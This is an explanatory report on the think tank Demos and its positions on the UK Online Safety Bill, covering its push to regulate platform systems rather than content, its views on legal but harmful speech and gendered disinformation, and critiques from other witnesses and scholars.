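# Demos on the UK Online Safety Bill and the regulation of online platforms

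## What was the Online Safety Bill, and what did Demos want from internet regulation?

The Online Safety Act 2023 is a UK law that requires social media platforms, search engines and other online services to reduce the risk of harm to their users. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces it. The government set out its first plans in 2019, and Parliament passed the law in 2023 after long disputes over free speech and how far private companies should police what people post.

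Demos is a cross-party think tank in London. Between 2019 and 2023 it gave evidence and published reports on the law through its digital research unit, the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media (CASM), which develops methods and software for studying public conversation online. Its main writers on the subject were Alex Krasodomski-Jones, who directed the unit, and Ellen Judson, a researcher there and later its head. Demos favoured regulating the internet from the start, but it had wider aims for regulation than the government did, and this led to much of its later dissatisfaction with the Bill.

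### From White Paper to Act

The law took four and a half years to get from first proposal to statute book:

- On 8 April 2019 the government published the Online Harms White Paper, a document setting out the law it meant to write. The idea went back to a green paper of 2017, as the Electoral Reform Society's *Tackling online harms to our democracy must be a priority* recounts.
- In February 2020 ministers gave an initial response to the public consultation and said they intended to make Ofcom the regulator. Their full response followed in December.
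- In May 2021 they published a draft Bill, which a joint committee of MPs and peers then examined.
- In March 2022 they introduced the Online Safety Bill itself in the House of Commons.
- In November 2022 they announced that they would drop the Bill's duties on content harmful to adults, which critics had attacked as a threat to free speech.
- On 26 October 2023 the Bill received Royal Assent and became the Online Safety Act. Its main safety duties took effect during 2025.

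The basic system stayed much the same from the draft Bill onwards. A service first assesses how likely its users are to encounter illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, how likely those children are to encounter material that could harm them. It then has a legal duty to take proportionate steps against those risks. Ofcom recommends steps in its codes of practice, and a company that follows the relevant code counts as having met its duty. A company may use other measures, but it must be able to show that they meet the duty. Ofcom can demand information from companies and fine them up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. As a last resort, it can ask a court to restrict access to a service in the UK.

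The largest services, which the law calls "Category 1" services, carry heavier duties. In the draft Bill and the 2022 Bill, those duties extended to legal but harmful content, meaning lawful material that the government thought carried a risk of significant harm to adults. A Category 1 company had to assess that risk, state in its terms of service how it would treat such material, and apply those terms consistently. It did not have to remove the material. The government confirmed this to the joint committee, and Demos welcomed the clarification in its 2021 evidence to the same committee. After November 2022, ministers replaced these duties with user empowerment tools, which are settings that let adults filter out some kinds of legal content.

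Demos objected to how the draft Bill categorised services. Ministers were to set the thresholds, based mainly on how many users a service had and what it allowed them to do. Demos wanted Ofcom to categorise services by risk of harm, using size and functions as evidence of that risk. It warned that otherwise a small, simple service where people came to serious harm could escape the stricter duties, while a low-risk service took on needless paperwork.

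### Demos at the White Paper stage

The UK Government published its *Online Harms White Paper* less than a month after the mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the gunman had streamed live on Facebook. In it, ministers described the task as protecting users from harm while keeping the internet open, and complained that companies had made slow and uneven progress on safety. Their headline aim was to make the UK the "safest place in the world to be online". To achieve this, they proposed a statutory duty of care, a legal obligation on companies to look after the safety of their users.

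Baroness O'Neill of Bengarve, a philosopher who sits in the House of Lords without a party, objected to this framing on the day the White Paper was published. She welcomed the paper but said it dealt with only part of the problem. In the debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Online Harms* (2019), she separated private harms, such as cyberbullying and fraud, which the White Paper covered, from harms to public goods, including democracy and the standards of the media.

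Demos took the same position, mostly alongside other organisations. In July 2019 it joined a statement with several organisations, including Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation whose advisers had worked out the duty-of-care idea in detail. According to Carnegie UK (2019), the signatories held that the duty of care should do more about harms to democracy. Other critics wanted to drop the duty rather than widen it. Nash (2019), in *Online Harms White Paper*, reported a joint letter from the Oxford Internet Institute, Open Rights Group, Index on Censorship and others under the headline that a duty of care was "not the right approach".

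The government's initial response of February 2020 did little to address the signatories' concerns, and they responded with a briefing for parliamentarians. Maeve Walsh of Carnegie UK explained their complaint in *Carnegie UK Trust joins joint action on online harms and a thriving democracy* (Walsh, 2020). She listed disinformation, the algorithms and attention-grabbing tools that help to spread it, and abuse that drives public figures, especially women and minorities, out of political life. She attributed all of these partly to design decisions for which she thought platforms should be accountable. She explained the gap in the government's plans by noting that one department was writing the law while the Cabinet Office led on elections, so each could treat the problem as the other's responsibility. In June 2020, a Lords committee under Lord Puttnam sided with the campaigners and recommended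 extending the duty of care to actions that undermine democracy. The government "largely ignored" this advice, according to Carnegie UK's *Increased online safety for people involved in the democratic process*.

The most detailed proposals from this period with Demos's name on them are in a submission by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. ISD (2019) developed the text "in collaboration with Demos, Luminate, Digital Action", so it is good evidence of the ideas Demos was helping to work out, but weaker evidence that Demos endorsed every detail.

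Much of it is about transparency, a term ISD thought people used too loosely. ISD asked for openness about four things: content and its moderation, advertising, complaints, and algorithms. No one can read everything on a large platform, so ISD proposed that a platform should count as transparent about public content only if outsiders can observe it by computer. This requires an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software request a platform's data. ISD considered Twitter's API the best available but wanted its free search to reach back thirty days instead of seven. It criticised Facebook for closing off data on pages that anyone could visit. Twitter ended free access to its API in 2023, which strengthens the case for making such access a legal requirement.

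Ministers had proposed that the regulator could ask companies to explain their algorithms, but ISD wanted it to audit them directly. Its staff would interview the people who built a system, examine its training data, read the source code, and run controlled experiments over time to see whether the algorithm was causing unintended harm. If a company refused, and the regulator had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the duty of care, it could seek a warrant, as the Information Commissioner already could under data protection law. The audits would normally take place on the company's premises, to protect trade secrets and personal data.

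ISD also suggested judging whether an online space is public by its size, its stated purpose, the barriers to joining and whether the members know one another. Closed groups and chat channels fell into a large grey area, and ISD said the regulator should presume they were private until someone showed otherwise. ISD did not want the regulator to monitor one-to-one messages. It pointed instead to WhatsApp's decision to cap the forwarding of a message at five, which slows the spread of a rumour without anybody reading it. The cap is an example of what Demos later called the systems approach, which regulates how a platform works and leaves individual posts alone.

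### Who should moderate?

Krasodomski-Jones set out CASM's own views on 29 October 2019 before Lord Puttnam's Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2019), he favoured a strong regulator and rejected the argument that technology moves too fast for law and that countries should rely on education and resilience instead. He called the Information Commissioner's Office "woefully underresourced". He also told the peers that Demos had taken money from technology companies for some of its work and would prefer a neutral source of funding.

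Krasodomski-Jones was much more doubtful about removing content. He said illegal material has to go and processes exist for that, but treating offensive or harmful but legal material the same way would mean an endless game of whack-a-mole. Nobody had settled who had the right to decide, either. When a platform takes down a post, users cannot tell whether the decision was legitimate, and he compared the large platforms to a police force that rules from above. His alternative came from a forum for supporters of Aston Villa, his football club, where members had elected a couple of people to look after it. Everyone knew them and respected their decisions, much as a neighbourhood might respect a familiar constable.

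Caroline Elsom of the Centre for Policy Studies, a centre-right think tank, gave evidence alongside Krasodomski-Jones and disagreed with him about the value of more regulation. She said that at least five regulators already worked in the field, and that new duties to check facts and verify users would burden small companies most, including some that might improve democratic debate. She would leave unpleasant but legal views online so that people could see them and recoil. Krasodomski-Jones replied that this works when a politician appears on national television before a mixed audience, but that people online are often among those who already agree with them, so nobody challenges their views. The disagreement depends on how often people online meet opposing views, and neither witness gave figures for this.

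A football forum is also an easy case. Its members share an interest and can get to know their moderators, and neither is true of a platform with hundreds of millions of users. Demos made the argument in more general terms in *Everything in moderation*, a paper on the health of online spaces. The author identifies three failures in the way most platforms handle moderation:

1. Users have no democratic say in it, either in principle or in practice.
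2. The architecture of the platforms undermines the ability of communities to moderate themselves.
3. Most platforms lack the shared culture and norms that help to hold back harm offline.

The forum illustrates the second and third failures. Its members could choose moderators because the site allowed it, and the moderators' authority rested on habits the members already shared. CASM also had some evidence that design affects conduct. Demos told the joint committee that another of its studies, *A Picture of Health*, had compared behaviour across online spaces and found that their design fuelled trolling and other bad behaviour.

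*Everything in moderation* says that state regulation "will in all likelihood fall short" of the root causes. If its diagnosis is right, a government that orders a company to remove more posts, or to remove them faster, will still leave users with no say in the rules and no means of running their own spaces. The order may also increase the company's power over users, because the company would be enforcing the state's priorities as well as its own. Norms are the hardest of the three to legislate for. Krasodomski-Jones told the peers that people had yet to learn how to take part in an online community as citizens, and that this might take time.

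### The Good Web Project

His broadest complaint to the committee was that democracies had not worked out what kind of internet they wanted. Britain and, to some extent, Europe had spent ten years talking about online harms and reacting to whatever came along, he said, while Beijing, Moscow and Silicon Valley had their own "visions of a positive internet". Whoever has such a vision gets to decide the limits of free speech and what political participation looks like online, so democracies were giving up that decision by not having one.

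About a year later CASM started a research programme on this, the Good Web Project. Its partners were ISD, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, which studies foreign interference in democratic politics, and Arena, a programme then at Johns Hopkins University. The project's aims were to help governments keep the future internet compatible with liberal democracy, and to measure and build public support for that.

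One of the project's papers, *Good foundations*, is about the protocols beneath websites and apps, the technical rules by which computers exchange data. It discusses two examples. New IP is a design from the Chinese company Huawei for a new way of moving data across networks. Critics feared it would give network operators, and the states behind them, tighter control over traffic. DNS over HTTPS, championed by the American organisations Mozilla and Cloudflare among others, instead limits what internet providers can see. When someone types in a web address, their device looks up the matching numerical address, and providers can usually see that request. DNS over HTTPS encrypts it, which protects privacy but can also bypass the filters providers use to block child abuse material or apply parental controls. *Good foundations* argues that such changes have large effects on people who use the internet,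 and that those who cannot write protocols need some way to challenge those who can.

A second paper, *States, corporations, individuals and machines*, examines the balance of power and how each of the four powers in its title might help or hinder democracy. According to the paper, authoritarian governments were the first to be wary of the web, and now governments everywhere want to change it, with no agreement on what should replace the present arrangement. The paper includes machines because artificial intelligence and "trustless" technology (systems such as blockchains that work without a trusted intermediary) remove some decisions from human control entirely.

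The project closed in May 2022 with a report by its director, *The Good Web Project* (Krasodomski-Jones, 2022). It starts from what democracies need in order to work, including public and private space, good information, free expression and protection for human rights. Krasodomski-Jones argues that democracies have left some of these functions to non-democratic actors, and that the functions should move into a layer of "democratic infrastructure" under public oversight or ownership. Ownership goes much further than oversight, because a public body that oversees a privately run forum is a kind of regulator, while one that owns the forum has to run it and decide what citizens may say there. Liberals have usually had good reason to fear giving a public body that power.

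### A programme wider than the Bill

By the time that report appeared, the government's Bill was already before Parliament, and its purpose was still safety. Demos had told the joint committee in 2021 that it did not think anyone could achieve the aim of making the UK the safest place to be online. The phrase seemed to promise protection from every foreseeable harm, but the draft Bill left out whole classes of harm. It largely excluded harm to democracy because it dealt with harm to individuals. Demos also objected that the draft treated privacy and free expression as limits on how far a company could go in pursuing safety. It pointed out that privacy often makes people safer, for instance from hacking, fraud or the malicious publication of their home address.

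Demos wanted a law framed around the things a democracy would like to see more of. It thought a British law of that kind could defend the open web, whereas another list of forbidden content would give authoritarian governments something to copy.

Some of the gap between what Demos wanted and what the government proposed was probably unavoidable. A regulator can check whether a company has assessed its risks and acted on them, but it cannot use fines to turn a company into a public square. Nothing in the Bill could have created publicly owned infrastructure or given users a vote on moderation. Demos accepted this when it asked the committee to treat the Bill as one of a larger set of measures. Its demands for the Bill itself were narrower and of a kind Ofcom could enforce: clearer duties on the design and algorithms of platforms, firmer protection for users' rights, and independent audits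 in place of the companies' own reports.

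## What did Demos mean by regulating systems instead of content?

Most of these demands came from the distinction between regulating how a platform works and regulating what people post on it. In May 2022, Judson discussed this distinction with the MPs examining the Bill. Demos followed up the next month with a paper, *Evidence on the Online Safety Bill* (2022), which has the fullest definition.

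Under a systems approach, the law requires a company to find out how its service makes harm more likely, and then to change the service. Demos thought harm came from the way systems, users and content interact, and wanted companies to act before it happened. A regulator might look at how users can contact one another, how algorithms shape what they see, what control users have, and how the company tests its decisions. A content approach treats the harm as being in the post itself, so the law names kinds of harmful post and requires platforms to reduce their number or prominence, for instance by removing them or ranking them lower once they exist.

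Demos accepted that regulating systems and regulating content overlap, since design affects what people post and see. Its September 2021 evidence to the joint committee included removal and demotion among the measures companies should use. But Demos objected to a law that assumed removal and demotion would work best.

That evidence also gives examples of risky design. If new accounts can post instantly, people can set up throwaway accounts for a harassment campaign. A company might scrap an algorithm that demotes harmful posts because the algorithm lowers engagement. William Perrin, a trustee of Carnegie UK and the former civil servant who created Ofcom, gave MPs an example that involves no harmful post. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Online Safety Bill* (2022) reports that he described an app that sends a phone many alerts because its owner put it down an hour ago, even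 though the owner may be a child who has gone to sleep.

### The televised debate

Demos explained the difference to the joint committee with two imagined cases. In one, somebody sends a politician an abusive post during a televised debate. Users report it, but the platform has so many reports that it takes 24 hours to remove the post. By then people have shared it thousands of times, and others have copied its wording into new posts, which continue after the original is gone.

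In the other case, the platform prepares for the debate. It prioritises abuse reports from the politicians taking part and suspends users who have persistently abused them. On the night, it lets only the politician's existing connections tag her.

The comparison makes the systems approach look a little better than it is, because the platform in the first case is slow as well as badly designed. The second case also includes a good deal of moderation, since staff who review reports and suspend users have to decide what counts as abuse. Only the limit on tagging works without anyone reading a post.

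That limit also shuts out a constituent with a civil question, along with the abusers. The lawyer Graham Smith (2021), in *The draft Online Safety Bill*, calls such measures "content-agnostic", meaning that they apply whatever a post says, and points out that they affect harmless and valuable speech just as they affect abuse. This seems a small drawback for one evening, as the constituent can still post about the debate, but a permanent limit would be harder to defend.

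### The case for regulating systems

Demos thought rules on design would do less damage to people's rights than rules on content. A government that tells platforms to act on a category of lawful speech has to define that category broadly enough to cover the harm and precisely enough for a company to apply. Demos expected companies to remove too much, using software that already makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. It cited research showing racial bias in moderation algorithms, and research suggesting that they may rate LGBTQ people's use of reclaimed words as toxic.

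Slowing the spread of all posts avoids this, because the company does not judge their content. Demos still told the joint committee that regulation was likely to lead to more removal of posts, and that a significant risk of harm could justify this if the restrictions were transparent, predictable and consistent and did reduce harm. It argued that a company with other ways to reduce risk has less need to remove lawful posts.

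Demos's best argument is probably the one about scale. It said that one post claiming an election was rigged may make a few people doubt the result, while thousands of them, amplified, can help incite an insurrection. Carnegie UK's *Is the regime systemic?* says that a single lawful post about self-harm may fall below the Bill's threshold for harm, but an algorithm that repeatedly sends such posts to the same person may do real damage. It also describes how Yorkshire Tea replied on Twitter to someone who had complained about its teabags appearing in a photograph with Rishi Sunak. The reply was popular, and so many people tagged the complainant that their account was inundated for a time. A law that sets a threshold for each post will miss harm that builds up from posts below that threshold.

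Some evidence points the other way. The legal academics Edina Harbinja and Mark Leiser cite American research finding that a few people account for most hate speech and most amplification of misinformation, and they ask whether regulating risk across a whole platform is the right response to so few users (Harbinja and Leiser (2022), in *[Redacted]*). But the platform's algorithms help determine how large an audience those users reach.

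Demos argued that regulating systems would be more durable because lists of harmful content go out of date. Its example was the metaverse, the virtual worlds that were attracting heavy investment in 2022, where people can harass one another directly without posting anything. A better and more ordinary example, from its 2021 evidence, is that TikTok users had started writing "unalive" to get past the filters that removed posts about suicide.

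Perrin supported the same argument with industrial history. In the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), he said that the detailed rules of the Factory Acts had failed over 150 years, because people found ways around them and new dangers arose that they did not cover. In 1974 the Health and Safety at Work Act replaced that method with a broad duty that is still in force. Harbinja, on the same panel, called the analogy between tripping on a floor and speech on the internet completely inadequate. People disagree more often about whether speech hurts than about whether a fall does. A broad duty is also less certain, which officials gave as their reason for preferring several specific duties to a general one.

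Finally, Demos argued that a systems approach was more technically achievable. It accepted that software could find some content reliably. PhotoDNA, for example, detects child abuse images by comparing their digital fingerprints with those of known images. The Internet Watch Foundation, which compiles such fingerprints, told a House of Commons committee in May 2022 that its list covered about 1.3 million images. Matching works because a person has already judged the known image, so the software doesn't have to interpret it.

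Disinformation is much harder, because what counts depends on context and often on intent. Demos said that platforms could not judge falsity at scale. Language models have become much better at reading context since 2022, so this objection is weaker now. Demos also did not want a regulator or a private company ruling on the truth of everything online, and that objection still stands.

Demos instead proposed requiring platforms to change the systems that help "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which usually means networks of fake accounts posing as independent people. A company can look for accounts acting together without having to decide whether what they say is false. This would also catch campaigns that a test of truth would miss, such as those Demos described that amplify true stories about violence by immigrants to stoke fear of immigrants in general.

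Action against fake accounts doesn't stop real people from sincerely sharing something false. Demos imagined posts that look like an official notice and claim that voting has moved by a day, on a platform that recommends them to hundreds of thousands of users and offers no authoritative correction. Limits on sharing would slow the posts down, but correcting them requires knowing the right date. It is easy to establish a polling date, but much harder to settle a disputed medical claim.

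### Why Demos thought the Bill was systemic mainly in name

Ministers said they had already done what Demos wanted. In *Written evidence submitted by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport*, DCMS and the Home Office told the joint committee in 2021 that the framework was "entirely centred on systems and processes". They said that focusing on individual posts would overburden companies because there were so many, and would push them to remove too much, whereas focusing on systems would remain effective as new harms emerged. Demos gave almost the same reasons, so the dispute was about whether the text of the Bill matched them.

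In June 2022 Demos welcomed the requirement for companies to assess the design and functions of their services. But the Bill tied each risk assessment to a category of content: illegal, harmful to children or harmful to adults. Companies had to assess how their design affected users' chances of encountering such content, so the assessments did not cover a risk like Perrin's phone alerts. Most of the measures the Bill named were also forms of moderation, such as removing posts, preventing access to them, or stating in the terms of service how the company would treat them. Demos added that a law about systems would not need the Bill's content exemptions.

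The government's own figures gave this complaint some support. Smith noted that in its impact assessment for the draft Bill, the government expected extra moderation to be the largest cost of compliance, at £1.7 billion over ten years. He also thought officials made too much of the fact that Ofcom would not rule on individual posts, and compared users' speech to a nail and the platforms to the hammer the government had chosen to hit it with. Companies would still have to rule on posts under Ofcom's supervision, he argued, and a user whose post was removed would lose just as much whoever made the decision.

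Carnegie UK was more positive about the 2022 text. *The Online Safety Bill*, its analysis from March 2022, described the Bill as "more clearly systems-based" than the draft. Risk assessments now had to be "suitable and sufficient", a standard from health and safety law, and the definition of harm now covered the way content spreads, such as being sent to someone repeatedly. Carnegie UK still thought the Bill fell some way short. Clause 9 required companies to reduce the risks of harm identified in their assessments, which could include risks from design, but also to minimise and take down illegal content. Carnegie UK noted that addictive design in itself did not seem to count as a risk, and expected much to depend on Ofcom's codes.

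By February 2023 the Bill had changed again, but in *Online Safety Bill*, Nash and Felton of the Oxford Internet Institute reached much the same verdict as Demos. They said the Bill tried to regulate both content and systems, did neither very well, and put content first throughout. So officials overstated the case with the word "entirely". Demos read the text more accurately, although clause 9 did give Ofcom some room to act on design.

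### What Demos asked for

Across its evidence of 2021 and 2022, Demos asked Parliament to:

- Separate risk assessments from categories of content, so that companies would assess the risk of harm to users from any source, and make them publish the results.
- Give Ofcom the power and the responsibility to audit algorithms, especially those used for content moderation and content curation.
- Open platforms' data to independent researchers, with privacy safeguards. The Bill told Ofcom to write a report on the subject, and Demos wanted the report to lead to a code of practice.
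- Place services in categories by risk instead of size.
- Add human rights, including privacy and freedom of expression, to the online safety objectives, which are the aims that Ofcom's codes must serve.
- Reduce the powers of the Secretary of State. Demos wanted to abolish the minister's power to make Ofcom change a code to fit government policy, and to add safeguards, such as oversight by a judge, to the similar power for national security and public safety.

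It also wanted companies to disclose how they had tested changes to their design and who had taken part in the decisions.

Of the items on the list, data access matters most to the others. Demos said that systems were easier to regulate because platforms already hold much of the information, but a year earlier it had told the joint committee that outsiders found the effects of curation algorithms extremely difficult to measure. Without data, Ofcom and researchers would have to rely on the companies' own accounts of those effects.

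Ofcom had practical objections to some of these proposals. Its officials told the House of Commons committee that the law might cover as many as 25,000 platforms, and they doubted that they could make purely risk-based categories work. They said Ofcom would see companies' risk assessments, but some companies might worry about publishing confidential information. Publishing the assessments without the confidential parts would address most of that concern.

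Perrin disagreed with Demos about algorithms. He told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that Ofcom did not need to see their inner workings, which even the companies might not understand after years of machine learning. He wanted to set outcomes and let companies make whatever changes were needed to achieve them. Judson, on the same panel, also wanted to judge companies by outcomes, but thought this would require access to data and effective audits. Their positions were perhaps closer than they sounded, since an auditor can test an algorithm's effects on users without reading its code.

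There was most agreement about ministerial powers. Ofcom accepted direction on national security and terrorist content but had concerns about direction on grounds of "public policy". Perrin said that under clause 40 a minister could reject Ofcom's proposals any number of times before Parliament saw them. Julian Knight, who chaired the session, replied that voters elect ministers, not Ofcom. That is a good reason to let ministers set broad priorities, but a weaker one for letting them rewrite codes that affect how platforms treat ministers' critics.

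### Harbinja and Leiser's objection

Harbinja and Leiser argue that risk-based regulation and duties of care do not suit speech at all, because nobody can reliably show which speech causes harm. Their main example is violent video games. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, journalists and politicians blamed such games for violence among young men, and more than 300 scientific reports followed. According to Harbinja and Leiser, scientists have since corrected the mistake. They suggest that if the draft Bill had been law in the early 2000s, services that host recordings of games might have felt obliged to remove them.

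They also compare the draft Bill with data protection law, under which companies assess risks to people's established rights. The draft Bill instead required companies to ask whether content might have a significant adverse effect on someone, even indirectly. They call this threshold hypothetical and expect public anger and lobbying to determine which risks get attention. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects free expression, requires limits on speech to be more precise than this threshold.

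Much of this criticism applies to the content categories, which Demos opposed too. A company doesn't need a theory about what makes people violent to make new accounts wait a day before they message strangers. When MPs asked her in June 2022, Harbinja agreed that the developers of a technology should ultimately be responsible for its safety, and she compared this to the rule that companies build data protection into their products. So she seems to have objected less to safer design than to duties of care over speech.

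Their point about causation is harder for Demos to answer. If companies must assess any risk of harm, without a set list of content, they and Ofcom have more discretion over what counts as harm.

### Measuring harm without judging content

Smith thought that even a law that regulated only systems would eventually have to judge content, unless companies treated all content alike. Suppose an algorithm keeps sending someone posts about self-harm. The company should limit repetition of everything, including football highlights, if repetition itself is the danger. But if the danger comes from repeating self-harm material in particular, somebody has to define that material. He noted that Carnegie UK had criticised the draft Bill for its categories but also complained that the Bill did not explain how platforms would deal with lawful racism and misogyny. Demos was in a similar position, since it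 wanted the law to cover disinformation that harms whole groups.

Judson told MPs that risk assessments should focus on the risk of harm to users instead of the risk that users would encounter harmful content, because the same post may badly hurt one person and leave another unaffected. The number of harmful posts is a poor measure of that harm. She asked whether a report of 500,000 harmful posts would mean that a platform had had a good day or a bad one.

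For some risks, her method doesn't require Ofcom to judge content. Ofcom could find out how many users report unwanted messages from day-old accounts, or how many alerts reach children at night, and see whether the numbers fall after a company changes its design. But a researcher can't learn whether an algorithm leads people towards extremist videos without deciding which videos are extremist.

Even so, classifying a sample of videos for a test is much safer than classifying every video to decide which stay up, because a mistake would distort a statistic rather than silence somebody. Demos's approach would move much of the judgement about content out of daily moderation and into the regulator's tests. Somebody would still have to choose what the tests look for, and a company that knew the choice could pass by suppressing that material. Demos had warned the joint committee of a similar problem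 in 2021, saying that the Bill could become a "content-based approach" by proxy.

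## Did Demos think legal but harmful speech should be regulated?

Demos thought legal but harmful speech should be regulated, provided the law dealt with the systems that spread it and did not simply push platforms to delete it. The draft Bill instead focused on the speech itself, and critics on several sides objected to how it defined harm.

### An adult of ordinary sensibilities

Clause 46 of the draft Bill defined lawful content as harmful to adults if a company had reasonable grounds to believe it carried a material risk of a "significant adverse physical or psychological impact on an adult of ordinary sensibilities". The impact could be direct or indirect. The government's notes listed serious anxiety, fear, stress and depression among the psychological effects, so content could meet the definition without causing a medical condition.

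The ordinary adult is a legal fiction that keeps the most easily upset reader from setting the standard for everybody. In a July 2021 essay, Smith described how successive subsections weakened it. Where content was likely to affect people with a particular characteristic, the company had to imagine a reader who shared it, such as someone with epilepsy watching flashing lights. Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, suggested that this also applied to survivors of experiences such as sexual abuse. If the company knew something about the person a post targeted, it had to consider that person's characteristics. Smith thought this came close to a veto, because a company that had received a complaint of serious distress would be reluctant to deny the risk.

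Smith also noticed that the draft Bill's test left out the word "reasonable". Dinenage said the test was already familiar from privacy law, but courts there ask about a *reasonable* person of ordinary sensibilities. Without that word, a post predicting that the world will end tomorrow might count as harmful, since anyone who believed it would be distressed. Smith could only guess why the word was dropped, but he pointed out that a law covering all misinformation has to cover credulous readers, because only they believe the more outlandish claims.

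Carnegie UK's *How is legal but harmful defined and addressed?* raises the opposite worry, that clause 46 could cover very little. In negligence cases, courts have tended to recognise psychological harm only when it amounts to a psychiatric condition, and they might read the clause in the same way. The duty attached to the clause was also weak, because a company's terms had to say how it "dealt with" harmful content, which could arguably include doing nothing.

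### The joint report of August 2021

Demos still wanted lawful content to stay within the Bill's scope. Hope Not Hate, a group that campaigns against the far right, published the joint report *Free Speech for All* in 2021 with contributions from Demos, the Antisemitism Policy Trust, Glitch (a charity that works on online abuse) and others. The report proposed that the police and courts deal with illegal content, and that platforms remove whatever broke their own rules. It called legal but harmful content a "design problem". An independent regulator would define such content, and companies would have to change their systems to reduce it.

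Not every contributor kept to this. Joe Mulhall of Hope Not Hate wrote that including legal content would keep Holocaust denial from spreading on social media, but a company probably couldn't ensure that without taking posts down. The joint report lists Holocaust denial among the things Facebook's own rules already banned, so Facebook could remove it by enforcing those rules. The difficulty remains for platforms with looser rules.

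The contributors also argued that regulating lawful speech was not new. Since 2003 Ofcom has had a duty to set standards that protect television and radio audiences from offensive and harmful material. Harbinja rejected the comparison when she appeared with Judson before the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 7 June 2022. She said that broadcasters address an audience from above, whereas social media users are talking to each other. She was right about users' posts, but the comparison works better for recommendation algorithms, which determine what millions of people see, much as a channel's schedulers do.

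Hope Not Hate commissioned a poll to show public support. Focaldata surveyed 1,512 people online on 20 and 21 July 2021, shortly after the Euro 2020 final and the racist abuse of England's footballers that followed it, and weighted the answers to represent the UK. Respondents chose the statement they agreed with more from each pair, even if they did not entirely agree with it.

| Statement most people chose | Share | Alternative | Share |
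|---|---|---|---|
| I am worried by the amount of extremist and hateful content on social media | 73% | I am not worried by it | 18% |
| Companies should have to remove harmful and hateful content | 73% | Companies have a responsibility to give all views a platform | 20% |
| I believe in free speech, with limits to stop extremist content and hate speech | 80% | There should be no limits on what people write, say or view on social media | 15% |
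| I do not trust companies to decide what is extremist content or disinformation | 74% | I trust them to decide | 19% |
| Companies should be legally responsible for the content on their sites | 71% | They should not be | 21% |

The wording limits what the poll can prove. Somebody who disliked clause 46 but accepted a ban on incitement to violence would have been counted in the 80 per cent, because the only alternative was no limits at all. In a separate question, 83 to 86 per cent said social media should not allow racist, homophobic, antisemitic or sexist posts, or Holocaust denial. That question did not include the fact that many such posts are legal.

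The results also suited Demos less well than they suited its partners. Most respondents wanted companies to remove harmful content, the approach Demos was trying to move away from. Most also did not trust companies to decide what was extremist, although the draft Bill left much of that decision to them.

### Gendered disinformation

Judson made a better argument in her own contribution to the joint report. She wrote about gendered disinformation, meaning campaigns that manipulate information and exploit stereotypes about gender to discredit people, usually women in public life. Her examples included faked nude images of women parliamentarians and threats against women journalists. She gave four reasons why the criminal law would miss most of it:

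- Gender was not a category of hate speech in UK law.
- A campaign may consist of many posts, none of them criminal by itself.
- The posts can look like legitimate speech, such as political criticism or satire.
- The people behind a campaign adapt. They misspell words or use coded images to get past software, and they would look for the edge of any new offence.

Parliament could extend hate speech law to gender, but it would find it harder to criminalise a campaign of posts that resemble ordinary political criticism. Moderators would find those posts about as hard to judge as prosecutors would. Judson's examples therefore support regulating lawful content only if the law targets something besides the posts, such as how many strangers can message one person in an hour.

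Some of the damage is also collective, but the draft Bill dealt only with harm to individuals. Demos told the joint committee in September 2021 that women may stay out of public life for fear of becoming the next target. It wanted the Bill to cover disinformation that harms a group in this way, even if nobody could point to an individual victim. But it said that false information is not harmful in itself, and that treating everything incorrect on the internet as a harm would lead to "incredibly damaging overreach". It also argued that because the draft gave political speech special protection, it could end up protecting political disinformation too if it had no duty to address it.

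The Free Speech Union's *Safeguarding free speech in the Online Safety Bill* (2022), a briefing from a campaign group, opposes any attempt to cover disinformation because political actors will exploit the label. As an example, it alleges that in early 2020 senior British scientists with links to China tried to suppress the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory by calling it misinformation. The example is strong, because several intelligence agencies have since judged a leak plausible. Demos could answer that action against networks of fake accounts does not depend on whether their claims are true. But that answer does not work when a company adjusts its recommendations to reduce the spread of harmful misinformation, because someone must first decide which claims count as harmful misinformation.

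Demos returned to the subject in July 2022 with *Voting online* (Judson 2022), which examined online conversations around that May's local elections. It described targeted hate against people in public life, normalised discrimination, and attacks on trust in elections. Judson concluded that the Bill would do little about most of these risks without changes to platforms' systems. The conversations can show that the risks existed, but her conclusion about the Bill depends on her reading of its text. Parliament did not take up the wider point about democracy. The Act has no explicit duty to assess risks to elections, according to *Upgrade the Online Safety Act*, a briefing from the fact-checking charity Full Fact.

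### Demos's argument from free expression

In its September 2021 evidence, Demos argued that regulating platforms could increase free expression overall. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Platforms already shape speech. They decide how long a post can be and whom to show it to, and they sometimes reduce a user's reach without saying so.
2. Abuse restricts speech as well, because it drives people out of public conversation.
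3. Freedom of expression is not absolute and does not include a right to speak in every space. Someone who loses a lawful post also faces no legal penalty.
4. A significant risk of harm can therefore justify restricting lawful speech online, if the restrictions are transparent, predictable and consistent and do reduce the harm.
5. The draft Bill did not guarantee those conditions. It told companies to "have regard to the importance of" free expression, and nobody could say what that meant or how Ofcom would judge it.

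There is some evidence that abuse drives people away. Izzy Wick of 5Rights, a children's digital rights charity, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that 43 per cent of UK girls keep opinions to themselves on social media because they worry about being criticised. One in five had stopped using it, or used it much less, for fear of harassment. The harassment figure supports Demos's case more strongly, since people who speak in public have to put up with some criticism.

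The argument is weakest when applied to the state rather than to platforms. A football forum can ban talk of rugby without violating anyone's rights, and Demos gave a similar example of a single-topic platform. But when a government tells platforms to act against a kind of lawful speech and can have them fined, the state is also restricting speech and must meet the stricter tests of human rights law.

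Demos proposed safeguards to deal with this. It expected platforms to remove too much in some cases and too little in others whatever the law said, so it wanted a right of appeal for people whose posts were removed and for people targeted by posts. It wanted Ofcom to check whether a company's decisions unfairly affected particular groups, and to audit the company's assessments of how its policies affected users' rights. Demos also objected to companies secretly exempting famous users from moderation.

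### What the free speech groups feared

The free speech groups had a good argument about incentives. Index on Censorship's *The Problems With The Duty of Care* (2021) calculates that a fine of 10 per cent of turnover could cost Facebook $8.5 billion and Google $18.2 billion. A company facing fines that large has a commercial reason to remove anything doubtful, and it usually gains little by defending one user's post.

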